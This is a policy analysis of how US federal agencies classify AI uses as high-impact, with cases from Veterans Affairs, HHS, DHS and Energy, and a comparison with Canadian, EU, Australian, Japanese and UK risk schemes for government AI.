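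Starr is persuasive about drafting job announcements, where an official can compare the text with published standards before anyone applies, but he gives no figures on how many agencies held back or what they lost by doing so. His case is weaker for screening and scoring. Both OPM and CDT stress that agencies may use high-impact AI, so the dispute is about whether they must test it first. An agency that has done the sampling and audits OPM describes has already done a good part of that testing, and leaving the high-impact category would mainly spare it the impact assessment and some reporting. Without them, an agency has little evidence that its reviews are independent, and so a weak claim to the exemption.

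### How agencies classify their uses

Agencies classed 445 of their 3,611 AI uses as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. Government Executive reports that 215 of these were at Veterans Affairs. The table gives counts from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* for selected agencies.

| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
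| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86% of the total. Not all of these uses are live. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact tools in development or operation at Veterans Affairs, which suggests most of the remaining 41 had been retired. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* put the number deployed there at 90.

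Some of the variation reflects what agencies do. Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, while much of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds, regulates or studies care. NASA says its count is low because most of its uses are in research and development. But two uses out of 447 is very few for a department with HHS's responsibilities, and both involve verifying people's identity. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that the department's civil rights office is also piloting ChatGPT in investigations, to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings, but that use is not one of the two.

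When HHS explains why an AI use is not high-impact, it often says that the outputs are not a "principal basis" for decisions. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes a tool at the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for children whom border officers have separated from their parents. The officers must send the office details of each parent, which arrive as a block of free text. The AI extracts the details and checks whether any are missing. HHS listed the tool as safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it determined that the tool was not high-impact, because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its outputs were not a principal basis for decisions.

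That reasoning is plausible under the justification test. But if the tool marks an incomplete notice as complete, staff may never ask for the missing details about a parent. No official will have decided anything, so there will be no recorded justification to examine. OMB counts this sort of inaction among the risks of AI, and a test based on the justification for a decision is poorly suited to finding it.

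DHS uses the same reasoning more often. In January 2026, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counted 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that DHS had presumed high-impact but determined were not. DHS described most of the 46 as supporting decisions rather than serving as their principal basis. One of them, a tool called ELITE from the data company Palantir, uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS says ELITE is not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. Although an address does not justify an arrest, it could determine which home officers go to, and an error could send them to the wrong one.

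Agencies can classify similar generative scoring tools differently. FedScoop reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, labelled a tool that used GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés as high-impact. HHS plans to have generative AI do "the first cut at scoring" on essays for health scholarships. FedScoop found that HHS did not list that tool even as presumed high-impact, although the definition covers access to both education and federal benefits. The scholarship tool was not yet in use, and officials may end up reading every essay themselves, but HHS should explain in its entry why that would take the tool out of the category.

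Agencies still classed most of their risky uses as high-impact after the memo changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those flagged in 2024, or 85%, were still high-impact. Another 32 lost the label, more than half of them on "principal basis" grounds, and eight gained it. The flagged share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA added hundreds of research entries. Without NASA, the 2025 share is 13.9%.

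Agencies have continued to reclassify uses since then, and they don't always give reasons. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that in July 2026, DHS downgraded a border identity app without a justification and erased the safeguards it had previously reported. Tom Bowman of CDT complained that when DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". DHS did give a reason for reclassifying a visa database, saying that the tool serves as an advanced search function. In the same update, DHS raised an airport screening tool to high-impact, so reclassification can also add duties.

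Other changes came around the April 2026 deadline for agencies to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop found that the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system. The Department of Energy removed it from Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at one of its laboratories. The timing could mean that the agencies wanted to avoid the requirements, but the original labels may also have been wrong, since staff can use Copilot for anything from tidying up an email to comparing job applicants.

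## General-purpose assistants: classifying the tool or the use

OMB's categories apply to uses of AI, but an agency usually buys a chat assistant once, for everyone, before it knows what they will do with it. The agency can classify the purpose of a résumé-screening tool when it signs the contract, whereas employees choose a chat assistant's purpose each time they type a prompt. A nurse might ask Copilot to polish an email about the holiday rota, then paste in a patient's record and ask which medicines the patient has stopped taking. The second request could well be a high-impact use, but the nurse makes it in the same chat window under the same licence, and nobody adds it to the inventory.

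Neither label fits everything the assistant does. If the hospital classes Copilot as high-impact, the duties apply even to the rota email, and somebody has to test a product that has no fixed task. If it classes Copilot as not high-impact, nobody has to test the summary of medicines.

### Two ways to draft a clinical note

In 2025 VA was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, which required VA to apply the minimum practices. The pilots evidently went well, and Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reports that VA wants a contract covering the whole department.

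VA staff could also draft notes with two general chat assistants: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA allows staff to enter patient information into both. A clinician can paste in the transcript of an appointment, ask for a note, and copy the result into the record. VA did not class either assistant as high-impact, so neither got the scribe's safeguards.

The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), began a review in October 2025 and issued a warning before finishing it. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memo of 15 January, reported that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals, had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Two teams, one with three staff, led VHA's AI work through an informal collaboration.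 Neither coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the assistants for clinical use.

VA OIG published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The best evidence of what clinicians did with the assistants came from an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. It contained 135 prompts, and the inspectors categorised 79 as clinical: 56 for clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. Most of the clinical prompts therefore had the assistants do much the same job as the scribe. The summaries also had a counterpart in "Summarization of Clinical Data", which Government Executive lists among VA's high-impact uses.

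The prompts came from volunteers, and one prompt might have been used for thousands of patients or none. They show that staff were building reusable prompts for clinical work, but not how much of that work staff did with the assistants, which VA had no way to measure. The inspectors counted 10,997 active users over 90 days on a discussion site about VA GPT, but people can join a discussion without ever using the tool on a patient's record.

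The assistants are harder to test than the scribe in one respect. The scribe has one defined task, so VA can run it on recorded appointments and count the errors. With an assistant, each clinician writes the prompt, and VA OIG cites research in which prompt wording strongly affected errors in medical text. Testing Copilot Chat with one doctor's prompt therefore reveals little about the notes another doctor will get.

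### No mention of AI in the incident reports

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses to a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This is slightly reassuring, because if the assistants often made glaring mistakes that staff recognised as the AI's, somebody would probably have said so in a report. But the reporting system had no category for AI, and patient records don't show which text an AI wrote. The patient safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a manager may classify an incident by what happened to the patient, without identifying the AI's part in it. For example, if a generated summary leaves out an allergy and the patient reacts to a drug, the report will probably describe a medication error.

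How much the search can show depends on how often people mention AI when they report incidents it contributed to. Suppose generated text had contributed to 200 of the incidents reported in a year. If one in ten of those reports mentioned AI, the chance of finding no mention would be practically zero. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be 13%, and if one in a thousand did, 82%. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the search cannot distinguish a safe tool from one whose errors go unrecorded.

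The search also covered every kind of AI, which makes the result look doubtful. By April 2026 VA had 90 high-impact uses in operation. According to FedScoop, these included tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It is more likely that the reports fail to record AI's role than that none of these tools ever contributed to a near miss.

### The case for leaving it to clinicians

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the assistants were comparable to search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. They had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One leader said federal guidance was to minimise "unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" and to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". After the January memo, a VA official described AI to Nextgov/FCW as no more than "a support tool" for clinicians and said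 that VA staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*).

There are good reasons for this position. OMB directs agencies in M-25-21 to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation, as VA OIG acknowledges. Clinicians know their patients and are already responsible for the notes they sign. Hospitals don't supervise how a doctor uses a search engine or a textbook, and a few central staff could not approve every prompt.

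VA OIG calls the search engine analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, whereas the assistants turn sources into new text, such as a record entry drafted from a transcript. This matters for checking because a doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page, but a doctor who reads a generated sentence pasted into the record will probably take it for a colleague's observation. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web, which makes it more like a search engine, but it still writes the answer.

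The argument from clinicians' responsibility has a different weakness. It would exempt the scribe too, because clinicians are just as responsible for the notes it drafts. If their review is enough to take a note out of the high-impact category, VA didn't need to put the scribe there. Otherwise, VA needs another reason to treat a similar note from Copilot differently, and it gives none in its inventory. Nextgov/FCW found that VA had not listed any use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

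Whether the clinician is the "lowest reasonable level" depends on the risk. A surgeon is the best person to notice that a note names the wrong knee. But a doctor who finds one missing allergy can't tell whether it is an isolated error or whether a popular prompt drops allergies from one note in fifty. Someone has to check many clinicians' notes to find out. The inspectors could also cite M-25-21, the same memo as the leaders they were criticising, because it requires safeguards "proportionate to the anticipated risks".

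VHA agreed in principle to define which clinical uses of the assistants it permits. It fully agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to them and to include AI in its patient safety programmes. All three plans are due in April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning. VHA says its guidance will require performance tests, impact assessments, monitoring and training for specified uses, and will set penalties for misuse. These are most of the duties that the high-impact label would bring, but VHA has not committed to using the label.

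John Bartrum, the health chief who signed the response in May, will not carry it out. Kime (2026) reported in July in *VA's top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* that Lee Payne, a physician and retired Air Force general, would replace him as acting under secretary.

### Commercial assistants in the inventory

The federal inventory is unlikely to reveal uses like these, because agencies can certify twenty common uses of commercial AI in bulk. In its 2025 reporting guidance, OMB explains that listing every instance separately would be "impracticable", but that the law does not let agencies omit these uses entirely.

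The resulting entries are very short. In the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the row for generating first drafts contains a "Y", the product name M365 Copilot and an estimate of 1–100 users. OSHRC, a commission that rules on workplace safety disputes, uses the same columns in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) and adds examples of commercial products. Neither form has a column for what the drafts are about or who relies on them.

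The exception for high-impact uses works only if the agency has noticed the use. The twenty categories describe tasks, such as drafting, transcribing and summarising, while the high-impact definition depends on the decision the text informs. An analyst who uses AI to condense a traffic study is "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report", and so is a doctor who uses it to condense a specialist's findings before choosing a treatment. The official who completes the form for the whole agency can truthfully tick the box without knowing about the doctor's use.

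Agencies can list a recurring purpose for which they use a general assistant, though OMB is right that they could not list every prompt. Government Executive counted 102 individual entries in the 2025 inventory for uses of some version of Copilot.

### The Copilot entries at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy had labelled the product itself as high-impact. The two entries that lost the label in April 2026, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were for Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. FedScoop describes them as the department's two deployed high-impact uses and says the department did not respond to a request for comment.

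Removing the label from a general product is defensible if the agency still catches risky uses of it. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) requires system owners to get the Chief AI Officer's approval before they deploy a high-impact use, even if the department has already approved the tool for something else. Under that rule, Copilot could lose its label, but a project that used it to rank job applicants would still need approval. The policy also requires users to check outputs to a degree "commensurate with the risks and intended use".

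But it relies on system owners to identify the high-impact uses, and whoever administers Copilot for a large laboratory may never learn that one manager has started ranking applicants with it. It also leaves contractors under existing rules, and a contractor runs Oak Ridge, so the approval rule may not cover most of the people who use Copilot there. The department hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it looked for high-impact uses at the laboratory and found none, or decided that a product doesn't count as a use.

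### Comparing the remedies

An agency that wants to check the summary of medicines but not the rota email can approve the assistant for a list of permitted uses, set duties according to the user's job, supply tested prompts, or log what people do with it and examine a sample.

VHA's plans come closest to a list of permitted uses. A list is easy to write and shows clinicians what is allowed, and the agency can classify each item like any other use. But the same prompt, such as "Summarise this record", can serve either a permitted purpose or a forbidden one.

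A strict list may also push staff towards other tools. In training slides, librarians at the Department of Veterans Affairs listed VA GPT and Copilot as approved, and the outside services Perplexity and OpenEvidence as only allowed. They answered the question of what staff could use with "Whatever pops up and isn't blocked!" and added a reminder that allowed does not mean approved.

Classifying by role would mean applying the high-impact duties to every account belonging to a clinician, hiring manager or benefits officer, for example. The agency already knows people's jobs, so it wouldn't have to ask what they intend to do. The duties would cover a doctor who doesn't think of a quick summary as a clinical use. But they would also cover a nurse's email about the rota, and miss a secretary who summarises referral letters for a doctor. Role is a better guide to who needs training and whose use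 deserves a closer look than to whether a particular use is high-impact.

Tested prompts would make an assistant more like the scribe. If everyone who drafts a discharge note uses the same prompt with the same model, the agency can run that prompt on old records and measure the errors. VA OIG recommends an organised approach to refining and testing prompts. During the review, its own inspectors used standardised, peer-reviewed prompts in Copilot Chat, then confirmed that the output was faithful to the sources.

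VA OIG says this use was not high-impact because its healthcare inspection teams do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. The VA official said something similar about clinicians. But the inspectors could cite a fixed set of prompts and a check against the sources, while VA did not know which prompts its clinicians were using.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to compare an output with its record, testing all 79 clinical prompts on 200 records each would take more than 2,600 hours, over a year's work for one person. Testing two well-chosen prompts would take about 67 hours. The agency would have to repeat some of this testing whenever the vendor changed the model, and clinicians could still edit the prompts after testing.

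Only logging shows what people use the assistant for. An agency could draw 400 prompts a month at random and have someone sort them by purpose. If 5% of all prompts were clinical, the sample would contain about 20 of them, enough to notice the practice and to compare those outputs with the records. The sample would usually miss rare uses. A use that accounted for one prompt in 10,000 would have only a 4% chance of appearing in a month's sample. Searching the logs for drug names or the word "applicant" would find more of these. Logs also contain patients' details and reveal how employees work, so the agency would have to limit who can read them. Logs would not show whether a doctor had copied the text into a patient's record, and VA lacks the label it would need to find out.

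Federal records law may not require agencies to keep the logs either. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers how to decide whether prompts, outputs and audit trails are federal records. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that AI use for "personal convenience" does not have to follow the retention rules. A doctor could easily regard a quick summary before an appointment as personal convenience. An agency that wants to sample its logs should therefore keep them whether or not the law requires it.

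Logging should come first, because an agency has to know the uses before it can list them or test prompts for them. VA can start with the prompts its staff shared. Of the 79 clinical prompts, 73 are for notes and summaries, so VA could list drafting notes and summarising records with a chat assistant as two uses in its inventory. It could then classify them as it classified the scribe and supply tested prompts for both. VA would not have to decide whether Copilot itself is high-impact, and the nurse could keep using it for the rota.

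## How other governments grade the stakes

American agencies must classify a use of AI as either high-impact or not. Canada scores each system and places it in one of four levels. The European Union lists high-risk purposes, then exempts some of the tools that serve them. Australia has agencies rate the risks of each use, and Japan leaves the classification to a senior official in each ministry. The United Kingdom relies mostly on guidance and published records.

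These schemes are easiest to compare when they are all applied to the same tool. Canada already runs a tool that summarises disability claims for the officials who decide them, and it closely resembles the invented benefits case.

### Canada's Claim Summary Tool

Veterans Affairs Canada uses AI to summarise veterans' first applications for two disability benefits. Its Claim Summary Tool picks out key details from the application and supporting records and arranges them for the official who decides the claim. According to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), the summary links to the original documents so the official can quickly look up the page behind a statement.

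If the summary clearly supports approval, the official can approve the claim without reading every document. Otherwise, the official has to read the entire file before deciding.

Suppose the summary omits the scan that confirms a veteran's back injury. The official can't approve the claim from the summary, so they open the file and find the scan. The rule makes officials read the file when an omission could otherwise lead to a refusal. It protects less against fabrication, because an invented injury could lead to an approval that nobody checks against the file. It also may not help when an omission only reduces the award. If the summary leaves out a specialist's description of severe symptoms, the official might approve the claim at a lower rate without ever seeing it.

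The department tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it. The department calls the test successful, but its public explanation has no figures on how often the decisions differed. It promises further testing and monitoring, tells veterans in their decision letters when AI helped process a claim, and lets them request a copy of the summary.

It also stresses that the tool does not make decisions. In the United States, that could start an argument about whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision, but in Canada the rules cover the tool anyway.

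### Canada's points and levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes generative AI that only assists an official, such as by summarizing client information that officers use to determine eligibility. The directive also covers pilots if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. It does not cover a generated summary of a news article for colleagues, or drafting that doesn't affect anyone's rights.

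This scope is broader than the American category because nobody has to establish how much the official relied on the summary. But the directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, and it exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them.

Canadian government departments use a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, to work out how strict the duties are. It has 65 questions that add points for risk.

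| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consulting the people affected or keeping an audit trail. If a project earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), the department deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise the risk score stays the same. The department then divides the result by 169. A score of up to 25% puts the project in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

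A project with 95 risk points, for example, scores 56% and belongs in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its total falls to 80.75 points, or 48%, and it moves to Level II. Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment in which mitigation lowered a raw score of 54 to 46.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches these duties to the levels in its 2023 text:

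| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | Human steps during the process and a human final decision | Same as Level III |
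| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments can also meet the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The duty to explain decisions also grows, from publishing an explanation of common results to giving an individual explanation with each refusal.

Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. Under Canada's May 2026 guidance on the questionnaire, peer review and human involvement still vary by level, but testing, monitoring and ways to challenge a decision are required at every level.

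### The European Union's list and its exemptions

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI by its intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Many of the entries describe government work, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police, helping officials examine asylum and visa applications, or helping judges research facts and law. The entry most relevant to the claim summariser covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

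Article 6(3) then takes some of these tools out of the high-risk class. It exempts AI that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It ties the exemption to four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- improving the result of work a human has already completed, such as polishing a finished letter
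- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers

The last of these is the obvious argument for exempting the summariser. The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory file handling. But Article 6(3) can be read in two ways. On one reading, a tool is exempt if its task is preparatory. On the other, it must also have no material influence on the outcome, because that is the reason for the exemption. If officials can approve claims from the summary alone, the summariser is exempt on the first reading but probably not on the second.

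The exemption never applies to AI that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or performance at work. A summary that arranges medical records by date probably doesn't evaluate anyone. If it also includes a comment that the claimant seems fit for desk work, the tool is profiling and is high-risk, even though an official decides the claim. A tool that selects which symptoms to highlight is somewhere in between. McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk AI. The guidelines may eventually settle some of these cases.

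The provider, usually the company that develops the system, is the first to decide whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. Like an American official who wants to use a tool, the provider has an interest in finding that the duties don't apply.

If the summariser is high-risk, its provider must test it, state its accuracy in the instructions for use, and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The benefits office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months.

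Before a public authority first uses the system, Article 27 requires it to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how and how often the authority will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. The authority then notifies the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

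None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). Older systems may have longer, since the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for AI they already used, unless its design changed significantly. In late 2026, a European benefits office can therefore use the summariser without any of the Act's high-risk safeguards, though data protection law applies.

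### Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom

In December 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which sets digital policy for the Australian government, released an updated AI policy and a new impact assessment tool. The policy covers uses in which failure or misuse could cause "more than insignificant harm", according to ACS (2025), an Australian professional body for IT workers. It also covers AI that influences administrative decisions, affects the public without human review, or uses sensitive or classified data. Most central government bodies must assess any use the policy covers, according to the Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. They would have to assess the claim summariser on at least two grounds, because it influences benefits decisions and reads medical records.

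In the assessment, the team compares the use with Australia's AI ethics principles and rates its risks. Australia's earlier policy, from 2024, used a matrix of likelihood and consequence to identify high-risk uses. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reports that the high-risk part ranged from moderate but almost certain consequences to severe consequences that were unlikely but not rare.

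A matrix like this is hard to apply because teams must decide whether to rate the likelihood of harm to one person or to anyone the tool affects. In the invented benefits office, 2% of summaries omitted a deadline, so an omission is unlikely for any one claimant but almost certain to affect some of the 40,000 people whose files the office handles each year. If the harm is moderate, the tool would be high-risk under the 2024 matrix using the second likelihood but not the first. A matrix needs a rule on which likelihood to use, because without one, two honest teams can rate the same tool differently.

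Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs is developing similar tools. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims* describes a prototype that extracts medical details from claim documents. In a February 2026 update to its public statement, the department disclosed plans for a voluntary trial of a Claims Document Reader, in which trained staff would still make the decisions. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, which uses an AI model to compare versions of agencies' statements, reports that the same update removed a commitment that staff would check all information from another tool, CLIKChat. The department may still require those checks, but the public can no longer hold it to that commitment.

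Japan's guideline deals specifically with how the government buys and uses generative AI. The Digital Agency wrote the first edition, dated May 2025, with two ministries. That edition had four criteria for high-risk use: who would use the system, what kind of work it served, whether it involved confidential or personal information, and whether an official would judge the output before using it.

By these criteria, the claim summariser is riskier because its summaries contain medical information and affect a benefit, but less risky because only officials see them and officials still decide the claim. According to the OECD, each ministry's chief AI officer decides which projects are high-risk and must report them to an advisory board. The board also reviews quarterly reports on generative AI. All 25 national ministries had begun using the technology by September 2025. A revised guideline with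 new procedures for high-risk projects took effect on 1 September 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI*).

The UK has no general risk scale for government AI. Its 2025 guidance, the *AI Playbook*, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also requires them to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. The claim summariser would probably need such a record, which covers how the tool performs, how humans review its output and how people can appeal.

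UK data protection law also has separate rules for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised these rules (summarised in King & Spalding, 2025), which give people the right to contest a decision and have a human intervene. They wouldn't apply to the summariser if an official actually decides each claim. The office could probably argue that an official who approves claims from the summary alone is also meaningfully involved, because approving them still takes some judgment.

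### The claim summariser under each scheme

The table assumes that an official uses the summary to help decide a disability claim.

| Scheme | Class | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Covered; Level I to IV by score | Impact assessment, bias testing, and peer review from Level II | A human final decision from Level III | Monitoring, explanations and ways to challenge decisions |
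| EU, from December 2027 | High-risk unless the preparatory-task exemption applies; always high-risk if it profiles | Provider's testing and the agency's rights assessment | Trained overseers who can override the output | Logs, monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
| Australia | In scope; the agency rates the risk | Impact assessment | Safeguards that the agency chooses in response to the assessment | Review as the agency plans it |
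| Japan | High-risk or not, as the chief AI officer decides | Classification and, if high-risk, a report to the advisory board | Official's judgment of the output, if the ministry relies on it to lower the risk | Quarterly reports on AI use |
| UK | No tier | Data protection assessment | Meaningful human control | Published record of the tool |

Whatever the tool's class, none of the five schemes expressly requires the official to compare the summary with the file.

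### Scores and categories

Canada's score is in some ways more precise than a yes-or-no category. A small change in the facts can move an American agency from almost no extra duties to all of them, but it usually moves a Canadian department by only one level. The Canadian department must also publish the results, so outsiders can see which answers produced the level and dispute them.

The questionnaire adds together scores for things that cannot offset each other. A project that got the maximum on every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, even though its effects on people's rights, health and income would be very high, permanent and irreversible. That score would put it in Level II, where a system may make decisions without direct human involvement. A real project with such severe effects would almost certainly gain points elsewhere, for instance for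 using personal data. But the data questions can add 55 points, more than all the impact questions, so the final level depends partly on how complicated the project is.

The scores are also hard to compare over time because the questions and scoring have changed, and the Canadian team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress (World Privacy Forum, 2024). Under an older version, a tool for managing employment insurance work scored 30 and was in Level I, with no peer review or public notice (Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*).

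Classifying AI by its purpose avoids the problem of adding factors together. Under the EU's list, AI that decides who gets a disability benefit is high-risk no matter how simple its software or how clean its data. But this approach is blunt, since a tool that decides claims gets the same label as one that highlights relevant passages. The exemption for preparatory tasks is meant to correct this, but it raises much the same question as the American phrase "principal basis".

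People can influence the result under either approach. A European provider can describe its product as preparing files for officials and leave out that officials may approve claims based on the summaries. A Canadian team can choose the milder answer when a question asks for judgment. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance backlog project, for example, the team answered no when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added no points. The project received one point because the decisions concerned social assistance, a category that includes disability claims. The team may have answered in good faith, but someone waiting for unemployment benefits would probably have answered differently.

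The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) removes that broad question about stakes. Teams instead answer separate questions about how reversible the effects are, how long they last, and how much the system affects rights, health and income, and they must explain their choices. This makes an implausible answer easier to challenge.

Teams are also instructed to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which works against caution. The rule is sensible for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has not investigated a risk can end up in a lower level than one that has investigated and found it. Giving unknown risks the highest score would remove this incentive not to investigate.

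Peer review is a partial defence against wrong scores. The Government of Canada's 2024 *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers consider whether discrepancies in the answers point to a different level. But peer review starts at Level II, so a project that wrongly scores itself at Level I doesn't get reviewed. Canada could have someone outside the project check a random sample of Level I assessments.

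### Whether a higher level means more checking of outputs

For the claim summariser, a higher Canadian level would add peer review by outside experts, staff training, public information and approval by more senior people. Peer review could improve the tool considerably if the experts examine real summaries. But an official could not use any of these steps to find out whether the summary of a particular claim is complete.

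The only duty that directly affects individual decisions is the requirement, from Level III up, that a human make the final decision. This matters a great deal for a system that would otherwise refuse claims automatically. The summariser already leaves the decision to an official, so moving it from Level II to Level III would not change who decides. The mitigation discount can also weaken this protection, because a project with a risk score of roughly 86 to 99 can fall from Level III to Level II by documenting enough safeguards, and a human then no longer has to make the final decision.

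The questionnaire also doesn't require a department to know how often its system's outputs are wrong. The 2025 text has questions about monitoring, logging overrides and training staff about automation bias, but none requires a measured error rate. The closest question to one about omissions is whether the system bases its recommendation on all the information the client provided. A team could truthfully answer yes because the software processes the entire file, even if the summary leaves out the most important page.

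The EU Act requires separate verification of an individual output in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match before the authority acts on it. So legislators can write a rule about checking outputs when they have a specific error in mind. For other high-risk uses, the Act requires overseers who can question the output but doesn't specify what they must compare it with.

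Veterans Affairs Canada's rule is better suited to a tool that summarises files. It specifies when an official has to open the file, mostly for claims that might otherwise be refused. The directive's 2023 text has no such rule at any level, so another department could run a similar tool at the same level and let its staff refuse claims based on the summary, without opening the file.

The main gap in the rule is claims that officials approve without reading the full file, and an agency could cover much of it by sampling. If it approved 20,000 claims a year from summaries, a second official could read 400 of those files in full in 200 hours, at half an hour each. If summary errors made 2% of the awards wrong, the sample would contain about eight wrong awards.

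## What the high-impact label requires an agency to check

An American agency that classifies a use of AI as high-impact must carry out seven minimum practices, which OMB describes in about two pages of M-25-21. The same practices apply to face recognition, power station controls and generated text.

The following example applies the real duties to generated text at an invented hospital, with invented figures. A veterans' hospital wants an AI scribe like VA's, which drafts appointment notes for doctors to edit and sign. At one appointment, a patient mentions a bad reaction to penicillin. If the draft leaves out the reaction and the doctor doesn't notice, the next doctor to open the record may prescribe penicillin.

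### Testing and assessment before use

The first practice is testing before deployment. The agency must develop tests and risk-reduction plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". If it has no access to the model or its data, which is common with commercial products, it must test from the outside. It can query the service and look at the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back.

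To test the scribe well, the hospital could record 200 appointments, with the patients' consent, and run the recordings through the tool. A nurse would listen to each recording and list what the note has to contain, such as allergies, medicines and doses. The nurse would do this before seeing the tool's draft, so that the draft doesn't influence the list. A colleague would then count the omissions, which are listed items missing from the draft, and the fabrications, which are sentences in the draft that nothing in the recording supports.

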